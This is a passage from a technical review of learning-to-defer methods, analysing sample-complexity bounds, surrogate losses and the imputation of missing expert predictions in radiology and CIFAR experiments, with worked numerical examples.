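The oddity comes from a loose step in the proof. Mozannar and Sontag first multiply the complexity by the share of cases the expert gets wrong, then replace this share with 1. Charusaie and colleagues tightened the step, so that for a 95% accurate expert the term is at most 0.1. For straight lines, this cap is the lower of the two figures until the expert has labelled about 200,000 cases. Even this cap is higher than necessary. Deferring every case to this expert gives a loss of 0.05, so not knowing where her errors lie need not add more than that to the loss.

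### Five errors in 100 cases

Suppose a radiologist who is right on 95% of images labels 100 images chosen at random. She will make about five errors, and in 93% of such samples she will make between two and nine. The labels are enough to show that she is accurate, but they contain too few errors to learn which kinds of images she tends to get wrong.

Suppose half the images come from an old scanner and half from a new one. The expert errs on 8% of the images from the old scanner and 2% of those from the new one. The hospital knows from its many other labelled images that the classifier errs on 5% of the images from each scanner. The best rule is to send the expert the images from the new scanner and leave the rest to the classifier. The system then errs on 3.5% of images, while the expert or the classifier alone would err on 5%.

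To learn this rule, the system checks whether she erred on more than 5% of a sample of 50 readings from each scanner. In 23% of samples from the old scanner, she makes two errors or fewer, so the system wrongly defers that scanner's images to her. In 8% of samples from the new scanner, she makes three or more, so the system wrongly keeps that scanner's images. At least one of the two decisions is wrong 29% of the time.

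The expert would have to label about 220 images from the old scanner to bring the risk of a wrong decision on it down to about 5%. That means about 440 labels for two scanners, or 2,200 for ten kinds of image with similar differences. These figures assume that someone has already sorted the images into the right kinds, whereas a network has to learn the kinds itself. If she labelled only 100 images of ten equally common kinds, she would label every image correctly in about six of them, even if she were equally reliable on all ten.

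Few training cases are useful for learning when to choose the expert over the classifier. Once the classifier is fixed, the rejector's choice changes the number of system errors only on cases where exactly one of the two is right. If each errs independently on 5% of images, exactly one is right on nine or ten images in 100.

The example resembles Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR10H test, in which a simulated annotator samples its answers from real people's labels. The annotator is right on 95.22% of images, and its accuracy ranges from about 91% to 98% across the ten classes. In 100 random images, it would make on average about one error on its worst class and 0.2 on its best. The test used 5,000 annotated images, which contain about 240 errors.

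Far fewer labels may be enough when the expert's errors are frequent and follow a simple pattern. Ramgolam and colleagues trained a model to predict the correctness of simulated experts, each of whom labels a certain set of classes perfectly. In the hardest setting on CIFAR-10, the model had 20 labelled examples per expert, two for each class. An expert who knew five classes and guessed on the other five would make about nine errors in those 20 cases, more than the radiologist makes in 100. She would have only a 1% chance of labelling both images of an unfamiliar class correctly, so two images per class would usually be enough to tell which classes she knows. This only works if the model can already recognise the classes and the expert's errors depend on nothing else.

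### When only the expert's predictions are missing

Charusaie and colleagues asked how joint and staged learning compare when there are n_l annotated and n_u unannotated cases. Only staged learning can use the unannotated cases, to train its classifier. For two labels, and leaving out the terms for unlucky samples, the system loss exceeds that of the best pair by at most

> joint: Rad(H, n_l) + 2·Rad(R, n_l) + 2·Rad(R, n_l·w/2)
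>
> staged: Rad(H, n_u) + 2·Rad(R, n_l) + 2·min{w, Rad(R, n_l·w/2)}

The factors of 2 come from a change of notation. The rejector here outputs 0 or 1 instead of −1 or +1, which halves its complexity.

Joint and staged learning differ mainly in the classifier's term. If the classifier's class has a VC dimension of 100, and there are 1,000 annotated and 50,000 unannotated cases, the estimate of this term is 0.81 for joint learning and 0.17 for staged learning. The unannotated cases do not reduce the rejector's terms.

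The result assumes that the classifier's class contains the best possible classifier, which predicts the most likely label for every input. On every input, a trained classifier is at least as likely to be wrong as this one. Its extra errors on the cases it keeps therefore can't exceed its extra errors over all cases, so a classifier that is nearly optimal overall adds few errors when combined with any rejector.

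The argument fails without this assumption, as the example with the four corners of a square shows. The assumption rules out the main weakness of staged learning, so the proposition isolates its advantage in how much data it needs.

Even then, the two formulas don't prove that staged learning is better. Each is an upper bound on the loss, and the method with the higher bound may still do better in practice. The bounds also differ partly because Charusaie and colleagues took the joint bound from the earlier paper, so only the staged bound is capped at w, though the same argument would cap both. They say only that staged learning can possibly improve on joint learning.

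Staged learning also does not change how fast the required number of expert predictions grows as the target loss approaches the best possible. To guarantee a loss within ε of the best, both methods need on the order of log(1/ε)/ε² annotated cases, so halving ε takes slightly more than four times as many. The growth rate is the same because the rejector still has to learn from the annotated cases, however good the classifier is.

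Jitkrittum and colleagues analysed this second stage separately, for a fixed model that can pass cases to a second fixed model. They fit a score to the difference in correctness between the two models, which is 1 if only the second is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. One term in their bound depends on how closely the best available score can match the true difference, and another depends on the sample size. Since both models are fixed, the sample only has to be large enough to learn the score.

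### Two experiments with opposite winners

Mozannar and Sontag tested what happens when all data are scarce. They trained their 28-layer network on subsets of CIFAR-10, with the simulated expert who is perfect on five classes and guesses on the others. Every training image had both a true label and an expert prediction. With 2,000 images, joint training with their loss reached a system accuracy of 70.12%, against 62.33% for the staged method Confidence. Coverage and the classifier's accuracy on the images it kept, both in per cent, changed with the size of the training set:

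| Training images | Joint, coverage | Joint, accuracy when kept | Confidence, coverage | Confidence, accuracy when kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25.7 | 62.8 | 69.3 | 50.3 |
| 2,000 | 35.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 | 59.0 |
| 3,000 | 40.4 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 66.3 |
| 8,000 | 46.4 | 80.1 | 73.1 | 80.3 |
| 10,000 | 46.5 | 82.1 | 65.9 | 78.7 |
| 50,000 | 71.4 | 95.4 | 72.1 | 92.5 |

The joint system deferred heavily to the expert when it had little data and kept more images as its classifier improved. Confidence kept about 70% of the images throughout, even when its classifier was right on only half of them. At 2,000 images, the joint system deferred more than twice as many images as Confidence did. The figures imply that the expert was right on about 69% of the images deferred by the joint system and 71% of those deferred by Confidence.

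Mozannar and Sontag attribute the gap to Confidence having to train two networks while their method trains only one. The steady coverage suggests another cause, which is that the staged classifier was overconfident after training on so few images. If so, better calibration might have closed part of the gap.

They also varied the amount of training data for chest X-rays, and their method performed best at every size. However, the validation set kept its full size of about 22,000 images, and tuning α on it requires expert predictions, so the test still relied on many expert predictions even when training data were scarce.

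Charusaie and colleagues made only the expert predictions scarce. They used the same kind of CIFAR-10 expert and a smaller network, and varied the share of training images that had an expert prediction. Staged learning trained its classifier on all the training images, while joint learning used only those with an expert prediction. Over ten random draws, staged learning was more accurate when most images had no expert prediction.

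The two results are compatible because staged learning had more data than joint learning in only one of the tests. In the test with 2,000 images, both methods used the same labels and expert predictions. In Charusaie and colleagues' test, the training set had 45,000 images. If the expert had labelled 5% of them, the joint classifier would have learned from 2,250 images and the staged classifier from all 45,000. A twentyfold difference in data can easily outweigh the benefit of adapting the classifier to the expert.

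Results from a third method support this explanation. Charusaie and colleagues first trained the joint network to predict labels on the unannotated images, then trained it to defer on the annotated ones. This improved on plain joint learning, but did worse than staged learning when annotations were few.

A similar two-step method did better on CIFAR10H, where Mozannar and Sontag had 50,000 unannotated images and 5,000 annotated ones. It reached 96.03% system accuracy, while Confidence reached 95.09%, no better than the annotator alone. So staged learning isn't always better when most cases are unannotated. Pretraining can give a joint system much of the same benefit if the annotated set is large enough for the second step.

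### The extra cost of a surrogate

The bounds for joint and staged learning assume that training directly minimises the system's errors in the sample. Training with a surrogate loss instead increases the number of annotated cases needed for a guarantee. Charusaie and colleagues' guarantee for Mozannar and Sontag's loss keeps the system loss within ε of its minimum if the surrogate loss is within ε²/(16K) of its own minimum. The error from a limited sample of n cases shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the number of annotated cases needed grows as 1/ε⁴, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/ε². Halving the guaranteed gap therefore takes about 16 times as many cases, rather than four times as many.

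With ten classes and a target of 0.05, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this amounts to about 4 billion cases, compared with 400 for the system loss itself. These are worst-case guarantees. In practice, 50,000 images were enough for good results on CIFAR-10. Charusaie and colleagues' full bound also multiplies the complexity of the scoring functions by 2(K + 1) and adds a term, which more data does not reduce, for how closely these functions can approach the lowest possible surrogate loss.

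The square root also appears in ordinary classification, where *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) and *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) study it. The rate is exactly a square root for the usual smooth losses, including the family that contains cross-entropy, so a better proof can't remove it in general. Piecewise-linear losses have a linear rate in two-class problems. For deferral, the 1 − t loss of Mao, Mohri and Zhong avoids the extra growth but is harder to train with.

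None of this separates the need for true labels from the need for expert predictions. Mao and colleagues' 2023 bound for consistent surrogates uses a single complexity term for the classifier's scores and the deferral scores. They note that a finer analysis could treat the two separately, as does *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025). As it stands, the bound can't be used to calculate how far 50,000 true labels make up for having only 1,000 expert predictions.

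## Filling in the missing expert predictions

Suppose a hospital has 50,000 labelled images but expert readings for only 1,000 of them. A model can learn from those 1,000 where the expert tends to be right and predict whether she would have been right on each of the others. The deferral system then trains on all 50,000 images as if she had read every one. This method is called imputation, and it can be hard, filling in a yes or no for each missing case, or soft, filling in a probability.

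The guesses let joint learning use every image, so the classifier can learn from 50,000 true labels and still adapt to the expert. They add no information about the expert beyond what is in the 1,000 real readings.

### Guessing an annotator's errors on CIFAR10H

Mozannar and Sontag tested imputation on CIFAR10H, which has about fifty crowdworker labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and none for the 50,000 training images. They simulated an average annotator by drawing one of each image's labels at random. They used half of the test images as the annotated set, the other half for testing, and the training images as the unannotated set. They repeated this with ten random splits.

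One network learned from the 5,000 annotated images to predict whether the annotator errs, and its predictions filled in the gaps for the 50,000 training images. A second network then trained with the deferral loss on all 55,000. The comparison included two methods without imputation: the two-step method, which learns the labels first and deferral afterwards, and the staged method Confidence. All figures are percentages:

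| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier, on cases it kept | Annotator, on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 96.29 ± 0.25 | 51.67 | 99.20 | 93.18 |
| Two-step | 96.03 ± 0.21 | 60.81 | 98.11 | 92.77 |
| Confidence | 95.09 ± 0.40 | 79.48 | 96.09 | 90.94 |

The annotator alone was right on 95.22% of images. Imputation improved on that by 1.07 points and the two-step method by 0.81, while Confidence was 0.13 points worse. The two-step method therefore achieved most of the gain without any guessed predictions. The 0.26-point difference between it and imputation is about as large as the spread reported for each method.

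The gain came from the images that the imputation system kept. The classifier was right on 99.2% of them, while the annotator would have been right on about 97.1%, which we calculated from the annotator's accuracy of 95.22% on all images and 93.18% on the deferred ones. Under Confidence, the classifier was right on 96.1% of the kept images and the annotator would have been right on about 96.3%, so keeping them gained nothing.

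This experiment can't show how close imputation comes to full annotation, because CIFAR10H has no human labels for the 50,000 training images. The annotator is also simulated. *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2022) points out that CIFAR10H provides only a distribution of human labels for each image. Drawing from that distribution averages out individual strengths, so the labels mostly reflect how hard each image is for people in general. A hospital needs to learn the strengths of one radiologist, probably from far fewer than 5,000 readings.

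### A three-step method for a handful of predictions

Mozannar and Sontag suggested that semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled cases together, might improve their results. In 2023, Hemmer and colleagues developed a method of this kind that produces an artificial expert prediction for every unannotated case. Any learning-to-defer algorithm can then train on the completed data.

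The first step is to train a network to predict the true label from all the training images, including those without expert predictions. Removing the network's final classification layer leaves the part that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Images that share features relevant to the label tend to have similar embeddings. This makes it easier to learn about the expert from a few examples, because a model doesn't have to learn from scratch what the images contain.

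In the second step, a small model called the expertise predictor takes the embedding and predicts whether the expert is right, not her exact answer. The model has a single layer in the experiments.

The researchers train the predictor on the unannotated cases as well as the annotated ones. One version uses FixMatch, an existing semi-supervised algorithm, which makes a weakly augmented and a strongly augmented copy of each unannotated image. Weak augmentation changes the image slightly, for example by flipping it, and strong augmentation distorts it heavily. Both copies still show the same thing, so the prediction about the expert should be the same for both.

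FixMatch first applies the predictor to the weakly altered copy. If the more likely answer has a probability above a threshold, FixMatch treats that answer as if it were a real label, called a pseudo-label. The predictor then trains to give the same answer for the strongly altered copy. Ramgolam and colleagues, who later used FixMatch for the same purpose, kept the original algorithm's threshold of 0.95. With that threshold, if the predictor gives a probability of 0.97 that the expert is right, the pseudo-label is "right". If it gives 0.8, the image is ignored for now, although it may pass the threshold later in training. The loss is

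> (average log loss on annotated cases) + λ · (average over unannotated cases of 1{confidence ≥ threshold} · log loss against the pseudo-label)

where λ sets how much the pseudo-labels count. The annotated cases also go through weak augmentation.

The other version uses CoMatch, which smooths its pseudo-labels using a memory of earlier cases instead of rounding them to yes or no. If two unannotated images have similar pseudo-labels, an extra loss term in CoMatch trains the model to give their strongly altered copies similar internal representations.

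In the third step, the trained predictor classifies the expert as right or wrong on each unannotated case, whichever is more likely. If the expert is classified as right, the artificial expert prediction is the true label. Otherwise, it is drawn uniformly at random from the other K − 1 labels. Both versions use hard imputation, because this step also rounds CoMatch's probabilities.

The random draw is harmless only when all errors count equally, because a radiologist who tends to miss tumours and one who tends to raise false alarms would get the same mix of artificial errors.

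### Two simulated experts and a radiologist

Hemmer and colleagues first used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. The task was to name the group, and each simulated expert's skill depended on the class. The expert H60 was always right on 60 classes, and H90 on 90. The researchers chose these classes by picking one at random and then drawing the others with a preference for classes that looked similar to it. On the remaining classes, the expert picked a class at random, again favouring similar ones, and gave its group, which could still be correct by luck.

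The training set had 40,000 images. The number of expert predictions ranged from 40 to 5,000, or from 2 to 250 for each of the 20 groups. With six predictions per group, the expert labelled 120 images, or 0.3% of the training set. About a quarter of the 100 classes would then have no image labelled by the expert, so the predictor would have to infer the expert's skill on them from similar classes.

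The researchers measured similarity between classes with EfficientNet-B1, an image network, and used the same type of network for the embedding. This helped the method because the simulated expert's strengths formed clusters that the embedding was well suited to represent. A real person's strengths may not follow this pattern.

The second data set contains chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, with true labels from a panel of three radiologists, as well as each radiologist's own readings. Hemmer and colleagues chose the radiologist with the most readings as the expert and detecting airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) as the task. This left 2,350 images, and they set aside those from 20% of the patients for testing. The number of readings available for training ranged from 4 to 500.

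These are real readings by one person, which makes the test much more informative than one with a simulated expert. However, the description of the data implies that the expert also sat on the panel that set the true labels. If so, her readings influenced the labels she was judged against, and she probably appears more accurate than she would against an independent panel.

The first question was how well the artificial predictions matched the expert's real pattern of right and wrong answers. The researchers measured this with the F0.5 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of "right" guesses that are correct, and recall is the share of the expert's right answers that the predictor identifies. F0.5 gives more weight to precision. For comparison, they ran FixMatch and CoMatch without the embedding, and two simpler models that used the embedding but not the unannotated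 cases. One was a single-layer network and the other a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Scores are in per cent, and each column gives the number of expert predictions:

| Method | H60, 40 | H60, 120 | H60, 1,000 | H60, 5,000 | Radiologist, 12 | Radiologist, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch alone | 68.8 | 74.9 | 79.6 | 82.7 | 72.6 | 87.3 |
| CoMatch alone | 75.0 | 79.2 | 85.3 | 87.6 | 76.8 | 89.8 |
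| Embedding, single layer | 75.7 | 79.3 | 81.5 | 83.8 | 89.0 | 92.3 |
| Embedding, support vector machine | 74.5 | 81.6 | 86.4 | 89.2 | 86.9 | 92.7 |
| Embedding with FixMatch | 79.7 | 84.1 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 92.6 | 92.0 |
| Embedding with CoMatch | 79.7 | 84.0 | 86.0 | 86.9 | 92.6 | 91.1 |

The full method was best when labels were very scarce, but simpler baselines matched or beat it as labels increased. For H60, the support vector machine was slightly better at 1,000 predictions and clearly better at 5,000. For the radiologist, the two simple models on the embedding matched the full method by 100 readings. The embedding made a large difference on the X-rays, where FixMatch alone scored 20 points lower at 12 readings.

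For the radiologist, the full method may have learned little more than that she is usually right. A predictor that always guesses "right" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the expert's accuracy. If she were right on 90% of images, this predictor would score 91.8%, about the same as the full method, whose score hardly changed between 8 and 500 readings. For H60, the same predictor would score roughly 65 to 70%, so the full method's 84% at 120 predictions shows that it did learn about the expert's strengths.

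The spread across the five runs is also suspiciously small. With 12 readings from the radiologist, the full method's score had a standard deviation of 0.00 using FixMatch and 0.11 using CoMatch, compared with 1.44 and 2.32 for the two simple models. Either the five runs shared the same 12 annotated images, or the predictor's output barely depended on which images she had read. Either way, the small spread doesn't show that 12 readings would work equally well for a hospital that drew a different set of 12 images.

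### What 99% of full accuracy means

Second, Hemmer and colleagues measured how much accuracy the whole system loses by training on artificial predictions. They tested three deferral algorithms: Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the staged method Confidence, and a method by Okati, De and Rodriguez that trains the classifier only on cases where it has a lower log loss than the expert. They divided each system's accuracy by the accuracy it reached when trained on a complete set of real expert predictions.

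With six expert predictions per class, Mozannar and Sontag's loss reached 99.02% of the full-annotation accuracy for H60, 98.81% for H90 and 99.12% for the radiologist. The other two algorithms each reached 98.83% for the radiologist. With the artificial predictions, every system beat the expert alone and the classifier alone.

A ratio of accuracies makes the loss look small because most of the accuracy doesn't depend on deferral. In the CIFAR10H experiment, the annotator alone, with no model, was 95.22% accurate, which is 98.9% of the imputation system's 96.29%.

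A better measure is the share of the gain that survives. Let F be the accuracy with full annotation, B the accuracy of the expert or the classifier alone, whichever is higher, and ρ the reported ratio. Then

> share of the gain recovered = (ρF − B) / (F − B)

Suppose full annotation gives 90% accuracy and the ratio is 0.99, so the system with artificial predictions reaches 89.1%. The share recovered then depends on B:

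| Better of expert and classifier alone | Gain with full annotation | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5 points | 82% |
| 88% | 2 points | 55% |
| 89% | 1 point | 10% |

The ratios alone therefore don't show how much of the benefit 120 predictions preserved, but for H90 they give an upper limit. That expert is right on at least 90% of images, and no system can exceed 100%, so the gain from deferral is at most 10 points. A ratio of 98.81% means that at least 12% of the gain was lost. If full annotation raised accuracy from 90% to 95%, the loss was 23% of the gain, and if it raised accuracy only to 92%, the loss was more than half.

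The radiologist's test set has roughly 470 images, too few to reliably measure differences of this size. The 0.88% shortfall is about four images, and the gain over the radiologist alone might also be only a few. The result is still useful to a hospital, because a system that beats the radiologist after 12 readings is better than no system. It is weaker evidence that the other 1,900 or so readings were unnecessary.

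The semi-supervised part of the method improved the system less than it improved the artificial expert predictions. With fewer than 400 expert predictions, it raised the system's accuracy with Mozannar and Sontag's loss by 1.99% for H60 and 1.25% for H90, compared with using the simple models on the same embedding. With Confidence, the gains were 0.53% and 1.22%. With the third algorithm, the gains were 0.40% and 0.06%, averaged over all numbers of expert predictions.

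### The check for bias

Artificial predictions could also make a system less fair. If the few annotated cases include hardly any older patients, for instance, the predictor has to guess the expert's skill on them from younger ones. Hemmer and colleagues measured bias by sex as the difference in system accuracy between men and women. For age, they divided patients into five groups and took the average distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. The changes relative to training on real predictions, averaged over all numbers of readings, were as follows in percentage points:

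| Algorithm | Change in bias by sex | Change in bias by age |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag's loss | −0.72 | +2.63 |
| Confidence | −1.53 | +1.74 |
| Okati, De and Rodriguez | +0.29 | +0.80 |

Hemmer and colleagues found no evidence of systematically amplified bias. That fits the results for sex, but bias by age rose for all three algorithms. With about 94 test images in each age group, a group's accuracy has a standard error of around three points, so the increases could be due to chance. The test is too small to show that artificial predictions are harmless for older or younger patients. The researchers recommend monitoring fairness wherever such systems are used.

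### Why hard guesses break consistency

Mozannar and Sontag's loss is consistent when the expert has labelled every case. We can check whether it is still consistent under hard imputation by repeating the derivation of the minimiser with guesses in place of the expert's real predictions. We derive the result below from the published loss, and neither paper states it as a theorem.

Write b(x) = 1 if the model guesses that the expert is right on x, and b(x) = 0 if it guesses that she is wrong. The loss on an unannotated case is

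> − log s_y(x) − b(x) · log s_⊥(x)

For a given input, b is a fixed number. Averaging over the possible labels and setting the derivatives to zero gives the same solution as before, with b in place of the expert's probability q:

> s_i = η_i / (1 + b) for each class i
>
> s_⊥ = b / (1 + b)

If the guess is "right", deferral gets a share of one half and the most likely label gets p/2, where p is the classifier's probability for that label. Since p/2 is at most one half and the rule defers on ties, the system defers however confident the classifier is. If the guess is "wrong", deferral gets no share and the system never defers, whatever the value of p.

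Suppose the classifier is right on 60% of one kind of image and the radiologist on 55%. The radiologist is right more often than not, so the best yes-or-no guess for each image is that she is right. With label probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the shares are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 for the labels and 0.50 for deferral. Deferral has the largest share, so the system defers and loses five points of accuracy on these images. If the classifier were right on 99% of them, the system would still defer and lose 44 points.

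A soft label of 0.55 avoids the mistake. The denominator becomes 1.55, so the first label's share is 0.387 and deferral's is 0.355, and the system classifies the case itself.

More data would not fix the hard version. The predictor in this example already correctly estimates that the radiologist is right 55% of the time, and the error comes from rounding that to "right". In effect, the system defers whenever she is at least 50% likely to be right, whereas the optimal rule compares her probability of being right with the classifier's.

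With three or more classes, the system can also defer too little. Suppose the labels have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the expert is right 45% of the time. Her predicted answer is rounded to "wrong", so the system keeps the case, even though its best label has only a 40% chance of being right. This can't happen with two classes, because the more likely label then has a probability of at least one half. On a yes-or-no task such as detecting airspace opacity, rounding accurate estimates can therefore only cause too much deferral.

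The annotated cases keep their real predictions, which softens the effect. If the expert has labelled a random fraction f of the images of this kind, the average weight on deferral is

> f · q + (1 − f) · b

With b = 1, the system keeps a case only if p is greater than 1 − f · (1 − q). In the example, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.55, f must be above 0.89, so the radiologist would have to label about nine in ten images before the system kept the case. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with six predictions per class, the expert labels three images in a thousand.

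Other losses have the same problem. In Confidence and in the one-vs-all loss, a separate output estimates the expert's probability of being right. If this output trains on the completed data, it learns f · q + (1 − f) · b instead of q. When the guess is "right" and f is small, this value is close to 1, so the system defers unless the classifier is almost certain.

### When hard guesses do little harm

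These mistakes happen only when the expert's chance of being right on an image is well away from both 0 and 1. If she is certain to be right on some images and certain to be wrong on others, rounding changes nothing and the system decides correctly in both cases. H60 and H90 come close to this, because both are always right on their strong classes and mostly wrong on the rest, and the classes are visible in the images. The CIFAR-100 results are therefore little guide to how well hard imputation would work with an expert who has a 55% or 70% chance of being right on most images.

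Hard guesses are also fairly safe with a very accurate expert. The CIFAR10H annotator is right on at least 90% of images in every class, so the guess should be "right" for nearly all images. With real predictions for one in eleven training images and an annotator who is right 95% of the time, the formula implies that the system should keep a case only when the classifier's probability exceeds 0.995, compared with 0.95 under the optimal rule. The system then behaves like a reject option with a very strict threshold and ignores how the annotator's reliability varies between images.

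The experiment is consistent with this. The imputation system kept only 52% of the images and was right on 99.2% of those. Hard guesses can't fully explain why it kept so few, though, because the two-step method used only real predictions and still kept just 61%. With an expert this accurate, the true label and deferral have almost equal weight on every clear image, so small errors in training can change whether the system defers.

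The radiologist may be a similar case. If the predictor mostly labeled her as right, the resulting system would answer only when the classifier was very confident and defer everything else to her. Such a system can beat both her and the classifier without learning anything about which images she finds difficult. The evidence for hard imputation therefore comes mainly from experts who suit it, and hard imputation did poorly in later tests with several experts.

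In *Semi-supervised Learning to Defer Algorithm for Lung Disease Diagnosis*, Chen, Jin and Wang (2024) also address the case where only some images have an expert prediction. Their multi-step method adds a consistency regularisation loss, which encourages similar predictions about the expert for similar images. (This sense of "consistency" is unrelated to consistent surrogate losses.) They tested the method on diagnosing airspace opacity and report that it outperformed several competing methods and improved various deferral algorithms when very few expert predictions were available.

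This assumption is reasonable if the radiologist's errors depend on visible features, such as a certain appearance of the lungs. It needs care if her errors are partly random. Suppose she is right on 80% of a group of nearly identical images. A model that predicts a probability of 0.8 for all of them satisfies the assumption and is correct. If a later step rounds that prediction to 1, she appears perfect on the group, and the system would defer to her even where the classifier is right 95% of the time.

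### Keeping the probability

Soft imputation replaces the yes-or-no variable in Mozannar and Sontag's loss with the predictor's estimate q̂. The result is still an instance of the cost-sensitive loss they proved consistent, with a deferral cost of 1 − q̂.

That proof guarantees the best decision for the stated costs, so it gives the optimal deferral rule only if q̂ equals q. If q̂ approaches q as the expert labels more cases, the decisions approach the optimal ones, even if she labels only a tiny fraction of the data. Hard imputation lacks this property because it rounds even a perfect estimate.

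Some deferral algorithms accept only an expert label, not a probability. They could still use the probability if the third step of Hemmer and colleagues' method drew the artificial prediction at random. For an image with q̂ = 0.55, the artificial prediction would be the true label with probability 0.55 and a random wrong label otherwise. Deferral would then have an average weight of 0.55 over many similar images, as with soft imputation. A large network can memorise the draw for each training image, so redrawing on every pass through the data would be safer.

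The harder problem is getting a trustworthy probability from so few predictions. FixMatch is poorly suited to this because its pseudo-labels are hard guesses. If the predictor gives a probability of 0.96 that the expert is right, the pseudo-label is "right" and further training pushes the probability towards 1. Leaving out the rounding in the third step would therefore not be enough, and the predictor would also need calibration on annotated cases it hadn't trained on.

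Other methods model the expert's probability of error directly, without creating artificial labels. *DeCCaF*, the method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), estimates the probability of human error from one expert prediction per case, then assigns cases to people within their workload limits. In fraud detection tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, it cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the baselines.

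The separate-output loss of Montreuil and colleagues also needs no guesses, since unannotated cases can train its classifier. They show that the expected loss exceeds its minimum by a sum of terms, one for the class probabilities and one for each expert. Each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an estimated distribution is from the true one.

With a loss like this, or with staged learning, imputing soft labels is of little use. The output that estimates the expert's reliability would only learn to copy q̂, which the system could have used directly. Imputation is more useful when the classifier must adapt to the expert, as it does under Mozannar and Sontag's loss with a small model. Then the imputed labels also influence which images the classifier learns to handle well, so a wrong label can make the classifier worse as well as cause a case to be wrongly deferred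 or wrongly kept.

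## Several experts who each label part of the data

The standard losses for several experts need every expert's prediction on every training case, so a hospital with several radiologists has more missing predictions to fill in than a hospital with one. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that such complete data rarely exist. Their example is a company that screens thousands of online purchases a day for fraud. A model handles most purchases, and human analysts review only the hardest, perhaps 5%. Training a deferral system would require the analysts to review ordinary purchases as well. They would also all have to review the same purchases, so a team of n analysts would cover only 1/n as many as if they divided the work.

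Public data sets have similar gaps. In MiceBone, a collection of microscope images of mouse bone, only eight of the 79 annotators labelled every image. In the chest X-ray data from the US National Institutes of Health, 22 radiologists each read part of the collection, with little overlap.

Leitão and colleagues also object that the standard methods ignore how much work each person can take. The optimal rule for several experts gives each case to whoever is most likely to be right. If one analyst is better than her colleagues on every purchase, she gets all the deferred purchases. Since her time is limited, she should take the purchases that the others are most likely to get wrong. Staff absences are a problem too, because a jointly trained classifier may be less accurate on the cases it was trained to defer.

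### Hidden choices and hidden answers

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, address both objections. They treat the system as a mixture of experts made up of M people and a classifier. A gating model replaces the rejector and gives each of these M + 1 decision makers a probability of receiving the case. During training, a separate network for each person estimates what she would answer.

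The training data do not include which decision maker should have received each case or what the experts who did not label it would have answered. Nguyen and colleagues treat both as hidden variables and use expectation-maximisation, a standard method for such problems. It alternates between estimating the hidden variables from the current models (the E-step) and refitting the models to those estimates (the M-step).

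The E-step starts from the gate's current probabilities and updates them using the true label y:

> P(choose n) ∝ g_n(x) · (probability that n gives to y)

Here g_n(x) is the gate's probability for decision maker n, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If an expert has labelled the case, the second factor is close to 1 if she was right and close to 0 if she was wrong. The method smooths the labels slightly so that the factor is never exactly 0 or 1 and the logarithms stay finite. If she has not labelled the case, the factor is her model's probability for y. For the classifier, it is the classifier's own probability for y.

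The E-step then estimates each missing answer. For an expert B who has not labelled the case,

> P(B answers c) ∝ f_B(c) · P(y | B answers c)^w

where f_B(c) is her model's probability for the answer c, and w is the probability of choosing B from the first formula. When w is 0, the estimate is simply her model's prediction. The larger w is, the more the true label pulls the estimate towards a correct answer.

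In the M-step, the gate learns to predict the updated choice probabilities from the input alone. The model of each expert learns from that expert's real answers where they exist and from the estimated answers elsewhere, while the classifier learns from the true labels. After training, the system keeps only the gate and the classifier, because the real experts answer the cases sent to them.

### One E-step by hand

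Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia, and the only possible answers are "pneumonia" and "healthy". Radiologist A has labelled it "healthy", and radiologist B has not seen it. B's model gives a probability of 0.8 that she would answer "pneumonia", and the classifier's probability for pneumonia is 0.6. With smoothing, a right answer gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one gives it 0.1. The first formula then gives:

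| Decision maker | Gate's probability | Probability given to the true label | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Radiologist B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Classifier | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

For B's missing answer, w is 0.52. "Pneumonia" gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.9^0.52 = 0.757, and "healthy" gets 0.2 × 0.1^0.52 = 0.060. After rescaling, the probability that B would have answered "pneumonia" is 0.93. Nguyen and colleagues run ten rounds of such updates before the M-step. The gate then learns to favour B on images like this one, and B's model learns to predict "pneumonia" with a probability closer to 0.93 than to 0.8.

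The increase from 0.8 to 0.93 is questionable because B has given no new answer. It comes from the true label and the weight the gate gives her. On cases she hasn't labelled, her model is therefore partly trained as another classifier, which can make her seem more accurate than she is.

Suppose all images like this one show pneumonia, B finds it on 80% of them, and w stays at 0.52. If 30% of her labels are missing, repeated E-steps and M-steps bring her model's estimate to about 0.84. The estimate reaches 0.92 with 70% missing and 0.97 with 90% missing. The error grows because there are fewer real labels to pull the estimate toward 0.80.

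### Fixing each person's share

Without a further constraint, the gate tends to send most deferred cases to the strongest expert. Nguyen and colleagues therefore set lower and upper limits on each decision maker's share of the cases, measured as the average of P(choose n) over the training cases. After each E-step, they replace the choice probabilities with the closest ones, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that satisfy these limits.

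The solution multiplies each decision maker's probability by a factor that is the same for every case, then rescales the probabilities. Suppose B is over her limit and her factor is 0.5. In the pneumonia example, her probability falls from 0.52 to 0.35, while the classifier's rises from 0.39 to 0.53. On an image where her probability was 0.95, it falls only to 0.90. B therefore mainly gives up cases that another decision maker could handle about as well.

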